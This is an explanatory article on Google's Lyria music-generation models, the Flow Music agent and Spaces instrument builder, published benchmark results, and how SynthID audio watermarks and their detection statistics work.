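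MusicLM did better than Riffusion on the researchers' automatic measures of audio quality, and listeners judged that its music matched the descriptions better. It could also generate clips of up to five minutes, longer than Lyria 3.5 can today. But its sound was 24 kHz mono, and it accepted only a description or a hummed melody, not lyrics. The transformer that handled structure was trained on 30-second excerpts, which are too short to contain most relationships between one verse and the next.

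Google has not explained why it chose diffusion for Lyria 3. One likely reason is that diffusion lets later parts of a song influence earlier ones, because the model revises the whole latent at every stage. A model that predicts tokens in order can't change the intro once it has reached the chorus.

### Magenta RealTime

DeepMind kept using tokens for live music. *Live Music Models* (2025), by its Lyria team, describes Magenta RealTime, a model that anyone can download, and Lyria RealTime, a more powerful related model that runs on Google's servers. Magenta RealTime is the closest thing to an openly documented Lyria. Some of the same people worked on Magenta RealTime and Lyria, including Andrea Agostinelli, the first author of the MusicLM paper, who contributed to Magenta RealTime and is credited on Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* product page.

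Magenta RealTime plays continuously while the user changes the instructions. The user supplies one or more prompts, as text or audio, and sets a weight for each. A network called MusicCoCa turns each prompt $p_i$ into 768 numbers, written $M(p_i)$, and the software takes their weighted average:

$$c = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,M(p_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Averaging "techno" with "flute" gives roughly the same result as typing "techno flute", and the user can shift the balance while the music plays.

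The model generates two seconds of audio at a time. Its input is 12 tokens for the style and 1,000 for a coarse version of the previous ten seconds, at four tokens a frame. From these it predicts the next two seconds in finer detail, as 800 tokens at 16 a frame. A decoder then turns the new tokens into 48 kHz stereo audio. The encoder and decoder are part of SpectroStream, the successor to SoundStream. On an Nvidia H100, a data-center chip, the larger version of the model produces 1.8 seconds of music every second, fast enough to play without gaps.

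The Lyria team trained Magenta RealTime on about 190,000 hours of mostly instrumental stock music, then compared it with two other downloadable models on 47-second clips. One test measured how far the generated audio's statistics were from those of real music. Magenta RealTime did best with a score of 72, followed by Stability AI's Stable Audio Open with 97 and Meta's MusicGen with 190. Stable Audio Open scored higher for following the text prompt, with 0.41 against Magenta RealTime's 0.35. The team thought this might be because Stability AI had trained its model using the same network that computes this score.

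In Magenta RealTime, a new prompt takes two seconds or more to affect the music. More importantly, the model can't refer to anything it played more than ten seconds earlier, so it can't build a song with a returning chorus. Riffusion's five-second clips had a similar problem. Magenta RealTime is therefore a useful guide to how DeepMind compresses sound, but not to how Lyria 3.5 structures a three-minute song.

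Lyria RealTime adds controls for tempo, key, brightness, density and individual stems. Its training recordings had no tempo labels, so the team used beat-detection software to estimate each recording's tempo and gave the model that figure, rounded to the nearest whole number of beats per minute. DeepMind hasn't published how it taught Lyria 3.5 to follow tempo, but it may have used a similar method.

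Magenta, Google's music research project, released Magenta RealTime 2 in June 2026. It has 2.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), about three times as many as the first version. Musicians can control it from a keyboard through MIDI, the standard format for note data, and run it inside a digital audio workstation. But generating music live no longer requires tokens. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) reports that researchers have adapted open diffusion models to generate a continuous stream block by block on consumer hardware.

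### From Lyria 3 to Lyria 3.5

Lyria 3 added the ability to write its own lyrics and gave users more control over style, voice and tempo, according to The Decoder's *Google brings AI music generation to Gemini with Deepmind's Lyria 3*. At its launch in February, the maximum track length was slightly shorter than the 32.8 seconds listed for the previous version in Google Cloud's *Lyria 2* documentation.

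Lyria 3 Pro, which added three-minute tracks and named sections, followed on 25 March. Google first offered it in the Gemini app to subscribers on certain business, education and premium personal plans, then extended it to cheaper plans on 9 April. Google Workspace's *Expanding access to longer musical tracks in the Gemini app* (2026) lists eight supported languages, including Japanese, Hindi and Portuguese.

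With Lyria 3.5, Google also promised clearer pronunciation and more complex melodies. Flow Music users got it first. PPC Land's *Google's Lyria 3.5 puts full-length AI songs in Gemini and the API* points out that the changelog for the Gemini API, which lets developers use Google's models in their own software, gives 3 September as the start of the public preview. Google announced both the API and Gemini app releases a day later, in *Create your best tracks yet with Lyria 3.5 in Gemini* (2026). App users can now choose between vocal and instrumental music, start from a template, and pick a short or a longer track.

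| | Lyria 3 | Lyria 3 Pro | Lyria 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release in 2026 | 18 February, Gemini app | 25 March | 29 July, Flow Music |
| Length | 30 seconds | Up to about 3 minutes | 30 seconds to 3 minutes |
| Inputs | Text; photos and videos in Gemini | Text and images | Text and up to 10 images |
| Lyrics | The model writes them | The model writes them, in sections on request | The model writes them, or the user supplies them with section tags |
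| Tempo and timing | Description in words | Description in words, named sections | Beats per minute, target length, timestamps |
| Main limits | Too short for a full song | About 3 minutes a track | No revision of a finished track through the API |

The table shows what Google and the press documented for each version, and the last two may differ less than it suggests. Google's current guide still calls the full-length model "Pro" in several places. Google seems to have adapted the guide from one for Lyria 3 Pro, so that model may well have accepted timestamps and custom lyrics too. The short model, Lyria 3, is still in the API under the name Lyria 3 Clip, and developers still use it to make 30-second clips.

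Lyria probably receives images only as text. The model card lists text as the only input, and *Gemini's Music Generator* explains that the Gemini app converts pictures and videos to text before passing them on. If the API works the same way, a photo of a beach can influence a song only through another model's description of it.

The sources also disagree about the audio's sample rate. The Decoder reported 48 kHz stereo when Lyria 3 launched in Gemini, but Google's developer documentation gives 44.1 kHz, the rate used on CDs. Few listeners could hear the difference, and both rates cover the full range of human hearing. Riffusion's pictures only covered frequencies up to 10,000 hertz.

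Lyria 3.5 appears to be the newest version as of early December 2026. DeepMind calls it the flagship music model on its developer page and still labels it a preview.

### A one-minute song through the API

Google documents two ways to lay out a song in a prompt. Timestamps assign instructions to particular moments, and section tags such as [Verse] and [Chorus] divide up the lyrics. The following prompt uses both:

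```
A warm soul song about moving house, in D minor, 96 BPM,
with Rhodes piano, bass guitar and soft drums.

The one-minute song opens with a Rhodes piano playing alone for 10 seconds. Bass and drums enter under a quiet voice for the verse, which lasts until 0:30. Strings and backing singers join for the chorus, which runs until 0:50. The piano then plays alone for the last 10 seconds and fades out.

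Lyrics:

[Verse]
Paper boxes down the hall,
paler squares along the wall,
all the keys that fit this door
won't be turning anymore.

[Chorus]
Leave a light on in the kitchen,
leave the radio on low,
I'll be halfway to the highway
by the time I let it go.
```

The tempo and the timestamps need to agree. At 96 beats a minute, a measure of four beats lasts

$$4 \times \frac{60}{96} = 2.5 \text{ seconds}$$

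so the intro fills exactly four measures, the verse and chorus eight each, and the outro four. Each line of lyrics gets two measures, or five seconds, which is comfortable to sing. At 85 beats a minute, the first ten seconds would contain about three and a half measures. Lyria would then have to start the verse in the middle of a measure, miss the timestamp or change the tempo. Google's guide does not cover such conflicts, so it is safer to do the arithmetic first.

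Google's filters first check the prompt. If it passes, the system plans the song's sections and generates the song. The response contains the audio and a block of text with the lyrics or a description of the structure. The audio is an MP3 by default. According to the guide, developers can also request uncompressed WAV, although DeepMind's model page lists only MP3.

The timestamps are instructions that the model may not follow exactly, unlike edits in a DAW, where a musician can place a drum hit to the nearest sample. Google says the prompt can "influence" a song's length, and publishes no figures for how closely the sections follow the requested times. The same prompt can also produce a different song each time. Google suggests trying out ideas first with Lyria 3 Clip, which is faster. Its 30-second clips are useful for choosing instruments or a mood, but they can't show whether the chorus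 of a one-minute song will start at the requested time.

Flow Music supports revisions but the API doesn't, so a developer who dislikes one line of the verse must change the prompt and generate another whole song. The Decoder's *Google's Lyria 3.5 music model now lets users edit individual track sections* presents section editing as a feature of the model, but since the API lacks it, Flow Music must be using either additional software or a capability that Google has not opened to developers.

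### How good the results are

DeepMind tested Lyria 3 on musical quality and aesthetics, vocals, audio fidelity, and how well the output followed the prompt. According to the model card, the company worked with music experts and compared Lyria 3 with several other models, including Lyria 2. Some prompts asked for genres, moods or instruments outside the range of the training data. DeepMind reported that Lyria 3 had significantly better audio fidelity than Lyria 2 and, with lyrics, followed prompts more accurately.

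The card gives no scores, number of listeners or names of competing models. It also gives no results for musical quality or vocals, which most people making a song would care about more than fidelity. Three members of the DeepMind team discussed the role of "vibe" and taste in judging music on an episode of the Google AI: Release Notes podcast, *Inside Lyria 3, Google's music generation model*. Researchers can measure taste, though it is hard to define, by asking many people which of two songs they prefer. *Music Arena* (2025) calls such listening studies the gold standard for music models, but notes that they are expensive and hard to compare with one another. Google published no figures with Lyria 3.5.

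Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, independently compares music models. Its evaluators hear two songs made from the same prompt, without knowing which models made them, and choose one. Its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company adjusts all tracks to about the same loudness, since people might otherwise favor the louder one. For songs with vocals, each model writes its own lyrics. The company converts the votes into ratings using the Elo system, which originated in chess.

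Lyria 3.5 came fifth of 13 models, with a rating of 1,051, in Artificial Analysis' early November 2026 ranking of songs with vocals, *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*. Suno v6 led with 1,144. On the standard Elo scale, that gap means listeners would choose Suno's song over Lyria's about 63% of the time. Lyria 3 Pro scored 1,048, and each rating has a margin of error of 18 points, so listeners showed no clear preference for Lyria 3.5 over its predecessor, although Google had advertised better vocals and lyrics. Evaluators can vote after ten seconds of each song, so the test may miss improvements in structure. It also doesn't measure whether users can control tempo and length more easily.

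An earlier ranking of instrumental music includes the startup's own models. In a September copy of Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*, based on users' blind votes, the results were as follows:

| Model | Elo rating | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Mureka V9 (first place) | 1,177 | 17 |
| Lyria 3 Pro | 1,102 | 13 |
| Lyria 3.5 | 1,085 | 14 |
| FUZZ-2.0 Raw | 1,034 | 22 |
| FUZZ-1.1 Pro | 1,014 | 22 |
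| Lyria 2 | 1,000 | Fixed reference point |
| FUZZ-2.0 | 998 | 23 |

The switch to Lyria probably gave ProducerAI's users better instrumental music. Listeners would choose Lyria 3 Pro over FUZZ-2.0 Raw, the startup's highest-rated model in the ranking, about 60% of the time. The ranking doesn't include FUZZ-2.0 Pro, the startup's last known model, or the early version of Lyria 3 that ProducerAI used in February, so the improvement on the day of the switch could have been smaller. More surprisingly, the startup had roughly matched Lyria 2 with $4 million in known funding. Its model builders were evidently worth hiring, even if Google had no use for the models. Lyria 3.5 scored 17 points below Lyria 3 Pro, but that means listeners would choose Lyria 3 Pro only about 52% of the time.

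*TTM-Bench* (Adorni, Papandrea and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Swiss university SUPSI, used software to measure how closely generated music matched its intended description. The researchers derived prompts from 100 commercial recordings and generated 26,000 half-minute tracks with 13 systems. They removed any vocals, then combined scores for the overall match with the text, for genre, and for tempo and tone color. Lyria 3 scored 0.634, up from 0.585 for Lyria 2 and effectively tied with two commercial versions of Stable Audio. The best downloadable model scored 0.541.

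Lyria 3 was also faster and cheaper in that study, returning a half-minute track in 11.6 seconds on average for 4 cents, compared with 36.4 seconds and 10 cents for Lyria 2. Adorni and colleagues used both models through another company's service, so the times include any waiting and downloading.

The researchers chose the weights in their combined score and wrote that the weights still need checking against human judgment. The score also doesn't measure how good the music sounds. But Lyria 3 had the highest score of the 13 systems for tempo and tone color, and tempo accounted for half of that score. This is the best public evidence that Lyria follows tempo instructions, at least in short instrumental pieces. Neither Google nor any independent tester appears to have published a similar test of Lyria 3.5's timestamps in full songs.

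## Making songs and instruments by conversation

Lyria turns one set of instructions into one song. In Google Flow Music, users instead work through the agent, which Google calls the Producer, and can ask it to revise the track.

### How the agent handles a request

Forsgren told the Verge that users could talk to the agent as they would to Gemini, ask about a new genre, and start creating whenever they wanted. The agent therefore has to determine whether each message calls for a reply or for music. Users can type or speak to it and supply audio or images, according to the technology site Geeky Gadgets.

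Google does not appear to have published the agent's design, but chat models normally operate other software through a method called function calling. Developers give the chat model a list of functions and explain what each one does. When a message calls for one of them, the model writes a short structured instruction, and the surrounding software carries it out. If a user typed "make the second chorus dirtier", the instruction might look like this invented example:

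```
function:     replace_section
song:         draft 2
start:        1:05
end:          1:25
description:  garage rock chorus, heavily distorted guitars,
              shouted backing vocals
```

The user gave no times or genre. The agent can fill them in because a chat model receives the earlier conversation with each new message. The agent may find the second chorus from the text that Lyria returns with each song.

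Music generation through the Gemini API is single-turn, so a user can't revise a draft with a follow-up such as "more fuzz". Developers could put their own chat model in front of the API to rewrite the prompt after each comment, but the parts the user liked would change along with the rest.

### Roman's argument for back-and-forth

Roman told the Verge that this conversation was the key difference between ProducerAI and other AI music platforms. Good music comes from exchanges that play out over time, Roman said, not from a tool where you "roll the slot machine" and take whatever comes out.

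"Slot machine" fairly describes the music generator in Google Vids, the company's own video editor. Google's help page tells users to choose a 30-second clip or a full song, click Generate, and click Recreate to reuse the prompt. ProducerAI differed less from its competitors than Roman suggested, since Suno and Udio had both released editing tools in 2025.

Still, there is a good practical case for revising. A short prompt leaves most of a song undecided, and people often find out what they want by hearing a draft that gets it wrong. Suppose a user cares about five features, such as the singer's tone and the feel of the drums, and each has an even chance of coming out right. Only one song in 32 will get all five right, because $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$, so a user who starts over each time needs 32 attempts on average. A user who can keep the good parts needs far fewer. The first draft has two or three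 faults on average, and each takes about two attempts to fix:

$$1 + 5 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 = 6$$

These numbers are invented, and the features of a real song affect one another. But the example shows that Roman's argument depends on each edit leaving the rest of the song unchanged. If every request changes the whole song, the user is still relying on luck, as with a slot machine, even if the prompt is better.

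### One song from draft to video

The Neuron's *This AI just made our podcast theme song*, a newsletter about the podcast episode with Kendall Rankin, describes how a song was made in April 2026. The host and Rankin asked for a "garage rock song about AI". The first draft had flawed background vocals. The host asked for "more fuzz", meaning guitar distortion, and the second draft was good enough that the podcast considered using it as its theme. They also requested a music video. Veo takes about ten minutes to make one, and the agent asks for creative direction along the way.

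The platform's other tools could have developed the song further. In the table below, requests in quotation marks come from the demonstration, and the others are illustrative examples.

| Stage | Request | Model or tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics | Write a verse about a chatbot that joins a band | Gemini, or Lyria if the user leaves the words to it |
| First draft | "Garage rock song about AI" | Lyria |
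| Revision | "More fuzz" | The agent writes new instructions, probably for Lyria |
| Changed section | Replace the second chorus | Replace, presumably using Lyria |
| Longer song | Add a guitar solo after the last chorus | Extend, presumably using Lyria |
| New version | Turn the whole song into a bossa nova | Cover, presumably using Lyria |
| Stems | Separate the vocals from the band | A stem splitter |
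| Cover art | Draw a robot in a garage | Nano Banana |
| Video | Film the robot's band on tour | Veo or Gemini Omni |

Google added the Replace and Extend tools in April. Its example prompts, listed by 9to5Google, included extending a lo-fi piano intro into a "massive dubstep drop" and trying five variations of a guitar solo. In May it added section-by-section editing, covers of full tracks, and videos made with Gemini Omni, a newer model, according to FutureFive Australia, a technology news site. The section editing was probably an improvement to the April tools, since their functions overlap.

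Users don't need to know the names of these tools. Google's listing in Apple's App Store suggests asking the agent to "make the bass punchier" or to sing in a deeper voice. TuneCore, which distributes independent artists' music to streaming services, gives the more technical example of adding a quarter-note delay to the lead synthesizer.

The agent could meet such requests by having Lyria generate the music again or by applying an effect to the existing recording. An effect can make a bass punchier without changing a note, but a convincingly deeper voice probably requires regenerating the music, which may change it in other ways too. The App Store listing mentions both "iterative refinement" and audio effects, so the agent may use either method depending on the request.

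### Changing one part of a song

Lyria's general design would allow software to replace one section and keep the others. Diffusion models usually do this by inpainting, a method developers first used to fill gaps in pictures. Google may use a different method for Replace.

Let $z_0$ be the latent of the existing song, and let $b$ be a mask that equals 1 at the positions to replace and 0 everywhere else. The model starts from noise and removes it in steps, as it would for a new song. After each step, the software puts the original song back outside the mask, with the amount of noise that belongs to that stage:

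$$z_{t-1} = b \odot z_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + (1-b)\odot\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\varepsilon\right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying position by position, and $z_{t-1}^{\text{new}}$ is the model's latest result. The network processes the whole song at every step, so it can fit the new chorus to the verses on either side. When the noise reaches zero, everything outside the mask is the original latent again.

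At Magenta RealTime's rate of 25 positions a second, the mask for a 20-second chorus covers 500 positions. A mask can also cover several stretches at once, which would suit another of Google's example prompts, replacing multiple choruses "at the exact same time", because the model could make the new choruses match. To extend a song, the software would add masked positions at the end and leave the rest unmasked. Different starting noise would give different versions of a guitar solo.

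A cover has to keep the song recognizable while changing everything else. One way to do this is image-to-image generation, which Riffusion's first model used to change a clip's instruments.

This kind of inpainting applies to a stretch of time, not to a single instrument. If a user replaces a 20-second guitar solo, the model also generates new drums and bass for those 20 seconds. TuneCore tells artists they can adjust the melody, rhythm or lyrics without starting over, but that doesn't establish whether the drums stay the same when the guitar solo is replaced. There seems to be no published test of this.

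Stem splitting does select by instrument. Many splitters use a network that estimates what share of the sound at each point of a spectrogram belongs to each instrument. If $X$ is the short-time Fourier transform of the full recording and $M_i$ is the estimated share for instrument $i$, the separated part is

$$\hat S_i[m,k] = M_i[m,k]\,X[m,k], \qquad \sum_i M_i[m,k] = 1$$

If the vocal share at one point is 0.7, the vocal stem gets 70% of the strength there and the other stems divide the rest. Errors are most likely when a voice and a guitar produce the same frequency at the same time. A wrong share leaves a faint trace of the guitar in the vocal stem.

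Stems are useful even to people who never open a DAW. rgb.ir's *Google Flow Music, formerly Riffusion* notes that someone laying music under a video can turn the drums down without generating the song again. It reports that all four plans include stem downloads, along with MP3, WAV and M4A files. But Google's help pages don't specify which instruments the stems cover, according to Sonilo's *Lyria 3.5 Flow Music Workflow for Video Soundtracks*, a guide from September 2026.

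Sonilo found other gaps in the documentation. Google's help pages explain how to group sessions and songs into projects but don't guarantee a record of each revision, so Sonilo advises saving accepted prompts separately and keeping the original song until an edit works. The help pages also don't mention analyzing a finished video. A filmmaker who wants the music to build at 34 seconds has to type that time into the prompt and line up the result in a video editor. Sonilo has a reason to emphasize this gap because it sells a competing tool that starts from the video, but its advice is sensible.

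### Building instruments in Spaces

Google calls Spaces its "vibe coding tool". In vibe coding, a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI model writes the code. A synthesizer built this way can calculate its sound from formulas, without using Lyria to generate audio. So it can respond as soon as someone presses a key, and the same settings can give the same sound each time.

An echo effect shows how little code some of these tools need. TuneCore's quarter-note delay, built as a reusable effect, comes down to one formula:

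$$y[n] = x[n] + g\,y[n-D]$$

Here $x[n]$ is the incoming sound, $y[n]$ is the output, $D$ is the delay in samples, and $g$ sets how loud each echo is compared with the one before. At 96 beats a minute, a quarter note lasts 0.625 seconds, or about 27,563 samples at CD quality. With $g$ at 0.5, the first three echoes have a half, a quarter and an eighth of the original strength. A producer can ask for "a longer tail", and the agent can raise $g$.

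The same formula shows the risk of using code one can't read. If $g$ is 1, the echoes never fade, and above 1 they get louder until the sound distorts. An experienced plugin developer would keep the knob's maximum below 1, but a producer with no coding experience has to trust that the agent did the same or test it by turning the knob up.

Google's own examples, as described by MusicRadar, range from a miniature piano played with the computer's keys to Node Atlas, a much more complex modular patching environment. In a modular instrument, the user connects separate units with virtual cables. For example, connecting a slow wave to a filter makes the tone brighten and darken repeatedly. Node Atlas has units for synthesis, playing samples, modulation and effects. The App Store listing also suggests building music games or a personal DAW.

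MusicRadar tried Spaces in February and made two instruments in about ten minutes. One was a granular synthesizer, which chops sound into tiny fragments and layers them into new textures. The other was a basic drum machine in the style of the Roland TR-909, with a probability setting for its patterns. If a hi-hat has a 70% chance of playing on each of 16 steps, a measure contains about 11 hits on average, in a different arrangement each time. In code, the rule can fit on one line:

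```
if (Math.random() < 0.7) playHiHat();
```

MusicRadar found Spaces "a little glitchy and unpredictable" but fun, and considered it the most interesting part of the platform. Making two working instruments in ten minutes is impressive, since a programmer would normally need hours. But MusicRadar did not report using either in a piece of music, where unreliable timing would matter more.

Roman described the mini-apps that users build as "shareable and remixable." According to TuneCore, the homepage shows Spaces, songs and videos from other users, and anyone can try remixing the public ones. Someone who finds a drum machine without a swing control can therefore ask the agent to add one to their own version.

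On 24 July 2026, Google added song generation and editing, stem splitting, and the creation of images, lyrics and videos to Spaces, Music Business Worldwide reported. Before that, Google had presented Spaces mainly as a place to build instruments and effects. Google's announcement that users could "do it all right inside Spaces" suggests, but doesn't quite establish, that apps built there can use the new functions. If they can, a bass player could build a practice tool that generates a funk song, splits it into stems and mutes the bass.

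### Taking a Space into a DAW

The plugin export that Google added in October lets producers run an instrument built in the browser alongside their other tracks. Google's announcement, quoted by Synthtopia, and a report from the Japanese technology site ケータイ Watch, *Google「Flow Music」、自然言語で作った音楽ツールをVST3/AUプラグインとして書き出し可能に* (2026), both list the formats as VST3 and AU. VST3 works on Windows and Mac, and AU is Apple's format.

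These formats work in many DAWs, but not in Pro Tools, an important one that uses the AAX format. Magenta released an earlier plugin, The Infinite Crate, as VST3 for Ableton Live and AU for Logic and Ableton Live, and warns that it doesn't support AAX. Spaces plugins should have the same limitation. The Neuron suggested in April that users might use a custom plugin in Pro Tools, but they would need a separate converter.

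Plugins also have to meet stricter timing requirements than a toy in a browser. A DAW passes sound to each plugin in small blocks and needs every block back before the previous one finishes playing. A block of 512 samples at 44,100 samples a second lasts

$$\frac{512}{44{,}100} \approx 11.6 \text{ milliseconds}$$

and all the plugins on a track have to finish their work within that time. If one is late, the listener may hear a click or a gap. The glitches that MusicRadar tolerated in February would be much more annoying in the middle of a recording session, although Google may have fixed them since.

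A plugin that calculates its own sound needs no connection to Google, but The Infinite Crate needs one because it plays music that Lyria RealTime generates on Google's servers. Users have to reset the session after ten minutes of continuous music. An exported Space that generates songs or splits stems would probably need a connection too, if Google allows those functions in plugins.

Spaces arrived in a crowded market. In *APG in the Age of A.I*, Smith reported a "phenomenal" increase over a few months in the number of products that developers submit to the plugin news site Audio Plugin Guy, and attributed most of it to AI. Synthtopia asked its readers whether all these new tools were becoming noise. This crowding is a serious problem for people selling plugins, but less so for a producer who wants one odd effect for one song. Google presented Spaces to producers as a way to fit tools to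 each person's working habits.

Google has also given artists time to build such tools in a residency called Flow Music Sessions. Doyle presented the latest results on 19 November, showing custom audio tools from the residency alongside visual works from Flow Sessions, its counterpart for Flow. Google (2026) describes Flow Sessions as a six-week program in which artists pursue a passion project. It had completed four rounds by July. Google chose to showcase audio tools in November, which suggests that it considers Spaces at least as good an advertisement for the platform as its songs. But Google had brought these artists into its own program, so their work is better evidence of what Spaces can do than of how easily an ordinary user could do it.

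### What testers asked for and what they got

Pearl (2026) described trying the platform in *Help! I Generated a Song With Google's New Music Model*, a Gizmodo article published just after the launch of Lyria 3.5. When Pearl signed up, the agent offered a greeting, suggested starting with a beat or an instrumental, and asked what Pearl had been listening to. Pearl took this as conversation. Pearl had been listening to the band Black Midi, but guessed that the platform would avoid imitating a named band and instead described the style as math rock, post-punk and avant-jazz, with many words, often spoken very quickly, telling disjointed and disturbing stories.

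Pearl expected a drum track, but the agent used the entire answer as a prompt and produced a complete song called "The Cartographer's Lung". The lyrics include directions to turn "at the third spleen", and the singer pronounces "cathedral" as "Cathy-drull". Pearl graded it "F-minus-minus" as an imitation of Black Midi and called it a very bad song, but liked it because it reminded Pearl of how wild and unpredictable AI products had been in 2022.

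Lyria arguably did better here than the agent. Pearl's description called for disjointed, disturbing lyrics, and the song has them. But the agent had proposed a beat or an instrumental, then made a song with vocals without checking whether Pearl had finished talking. That is an awkward mistake for a product whose selling point is conversation, and a single follow-up question would have prevented it. The agent offered options for refining the song, but Pearl never tried them, so the test is little evidence of how well revisions work.

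The Neuron's demonstration is better evidence on revisions, since the second draft improved on the first. But the test was favorable, because a member of the Flow Music team took part and fuzz is an easy request. Distorted guitars are common in rock recordings, and people often mention them when describing the music.

Users on Hacker News, a technology forum, made harder requests in April. One asked for instrumental progressive metal in which a keyboard and a guitar play solos in unison and then answer each other's phrases, but the keyboards eventually vanished. Another tried to imitate Angine de Poitrine, a band that uses microtones (pitches between the notes of the standard Western scale). That user said the platform ignored the microtones, and suspected that the training data contained too few examples. A third complained of getting the same generic electronic beat even when asking for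 something creative.

These commenters were anonymous, and Google has updated the model since. But their complaints fit MusicRadar's view that the platform produces convincing imitations of a genre that lack "soul, flair and humanity". They also suggest that users can get close to a familiar style but have much more trouble getting an unusual tuning or a particular relationship between two instruments. Musicians tend to care about those details. Another Hacker News commenter sensibly proposed judging such tools by whether they bring people closer to the specific thing they wanted to make. Nobody seems to have tested Flow Music this way, for example by giving musicians a target song and counting the revisions they need.

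Most of the musicians who praise the platform by name have ties to it. Alex Pall of The Chainsmokers, who were advisers to the startup, called it "truly crafted around the musician's experience" in a statement quoted by Music Business Worldwide, and credited the founders with being both highly technical and natural musicians. Forsgren wrote that the team were bandmates who built the platform to "amplify our own creativity". Lecrae and the singer Anjulie helped develop it, according to Roth. The musicians' involvement probably improved the product, but it also makes their praise weaker evidence of how other musicians would find it.

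Roman also described using ProducerAI personally to make birthday songs for family and workout soundtracks, and to experiment with blending genres. An occasional mispronounced word or missing keyboard would matter little in a birthday song, but a musician finishing a track for release would need more precise control. So far, the published tests offer little evidence that the agent can provide it.

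## Watermarks and filters on what the platform produces

Flow Music users can download a finished song and upload it anywhere. The SynthID watermark is meant to let software identify the song later. Google also filters users' requests and the songs that Lyria returns.

### How a song carries a mark that nobody hears

An audio watermark is a small change spread through a recording, which listeners don't notice but a matching detector recognizes. A simple version adds a secret pattern to the music:

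$$y[n] = x[n] + \alpha\,p[n]$$

Here $x[n]$ is the original recording, $p[n]$ is either +1 or −1 in an order that only the detector's owner knows, and $\alpha$ is a very small number. The detector multiplies each of the $N$ samples by the pattern and takes the average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n y[n]\,p[n] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n x[n]\,p[n] + \alpha$$

The music is unrelated to the pattern, so its products are negative about as often as positive and mostly cancel out. The mark adds $\alpha$ every time. If the samples were independent, the music would typically leave a remainder of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the music. If the mark is 1% as strong as the music, or 40 decibels quieter, then after one second at CD quality it is only about twice the typical remainder, which could be chance. After ten seconds it is 6.6 times the remainder, which chance would almost never produce.

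A constant hiss at that level could still be audible in quiet passages, so modern systems use one neural network to fit the mark to each recording and another to detect it. Developers train the two together, penalizing audible changes and distorting the marked audio before it reaches the detector, so that the networks learn to produce marks that are hard to hear but still detectable after distortion.

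According to Google DeepMind, SynthID converts the waveform into a spectrogram, adds the mark, and converts the spectrogram back into a waveform so that the mark is inaudible. Since SynthID starts from a waveform, Google probably marks Lyria's audio after the decoder has produced it. Google DeepMind (2023) announced the audio version along with the first Lyria model. By May 2026 Google had marked 60,000 years of audio, according to PPC Land. That equals about ten billion three-minute songs, though the total presumably includes synthesized speech.

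Google has published much less about SynthID's accuracy on audio than on images. In DeepMind's 2025 image paper, the detector found 99.72% of marked images after the harshest alterations tested, at a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked ones. There seems to be no equivalent paper for audio, only Google DeepMind's general statement that the mark survives many common modifications.

### Who can run the detector

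Anyone signed in to the Gemini app can upload a song and ask whether Google's AI made it. Google limits users to about ten audio checks a day, and each file must be shorter than an hour, according to its page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. Gemini can also report which part of a file contains the watermark. When Google introduced video checks, it gave the example of a mark in the audio "between 10-20 secs". Gemini also uses "its own reasoning" to answer, so its answer may not be based on a watermark unless it explicitly says it found SynthID.

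Google also runs a separate website for checking files. Google's *SynthID Detector* describes the site's launch in May 2025, when journalists and researchers had to join a waitlist. Google has since decided to open it to everyone, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. The new version also recognizes marked content from partners, including OpenAI and Nvidia. OpenAI has put SynthID in supported audio since 31 July 2026, so a positive result on the site no longer means Google made the file. Gemini still recognizes only Google's own content.

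A positive result also doesn't mean that AI made the whole song. A musician might have written and sung everything except a guitar solo from Lyria.

A negative result doesn't rule out that Google's AI made the file, although Google tells Gemini users that it does. Google also warns that the detector may miss a mark after many alterations. Songs that ProducerAI users made in 2025 with the startup's FUZZ models presumably carry no mark. The sound of a synthesizer exported from Spaces probably carries none either, if the synthesizer calculates that sound inside a DAW.

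### Why the same result can mean different things

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if marked songs are rare. Let $p$ be the share of songs that carry the mark, $s$ the share of marked songs that the detector finds, and $f$ the share of unmarked songs that it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged song really carries the mark is

$$P(\text{marked}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

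A hypothetical service scans 100 million songs with a detector that finds 95% of watermarked songs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. These rates are invented because Google has published none for audio.

| Songs that carry the mark | Correct flags | False alarms | Chance that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,500,000 | 90,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 950,000 | 99,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95,000 | 99,900 | 49% |
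| 1 in 10,000 | 9,500 | 99,990 | 9% |

Google first announced the watermark for Lyria in November 2023, so any flag on a recording released before then would be a false alarm. A service would do better to scan new uploads than its back catalogue.

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than detecting a few more marked songs. At one false alarm per million unmarked songs, 99% of the flags in the last row would be correct. PPC Land reports that Google sets its image detector's false-alarm rate well below 1% for this reason.

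Such low false-alarm rates are hard to verify from outside. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested AudioSeal, an openly available watermark, on 46 unmarked clips and got no false alarms. With so few clips, the true rate could still be as high as 7.7%. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million unmarked songs without a false alarm. Google has access to that many through YouTube, but doesn't appear to have published such a test.

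### How well watermarks survive

None of the three studies below tested SynthID, so they show only what comparable systems can do. They also distinguish between detecting a mark and reading the short message, such as an identification number, that many marks contain. A label saying "made with AI" requires only detection.

Ordinary compression does fairly little damage to the better watermarks. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the open watermarks they ranked kept at least 99.6% of their message after conversion to MP3. But only six of their 46 source clips were music, and the rest were speech.

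In *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*, Özer, Choi and colleagues at Sony AI (2025) got more mixed results from a broader test of four systems under 20 kinds of distortion, using music, speech and environmental sounds. After MP3 compression, two systems usually delivered their full message and two usually didn't. One of the two that failed, WavMark, did almost perfectly in Kazempourradi and colleagues' test a year later, so results evidently depend a good deal on how researchers set up the test.

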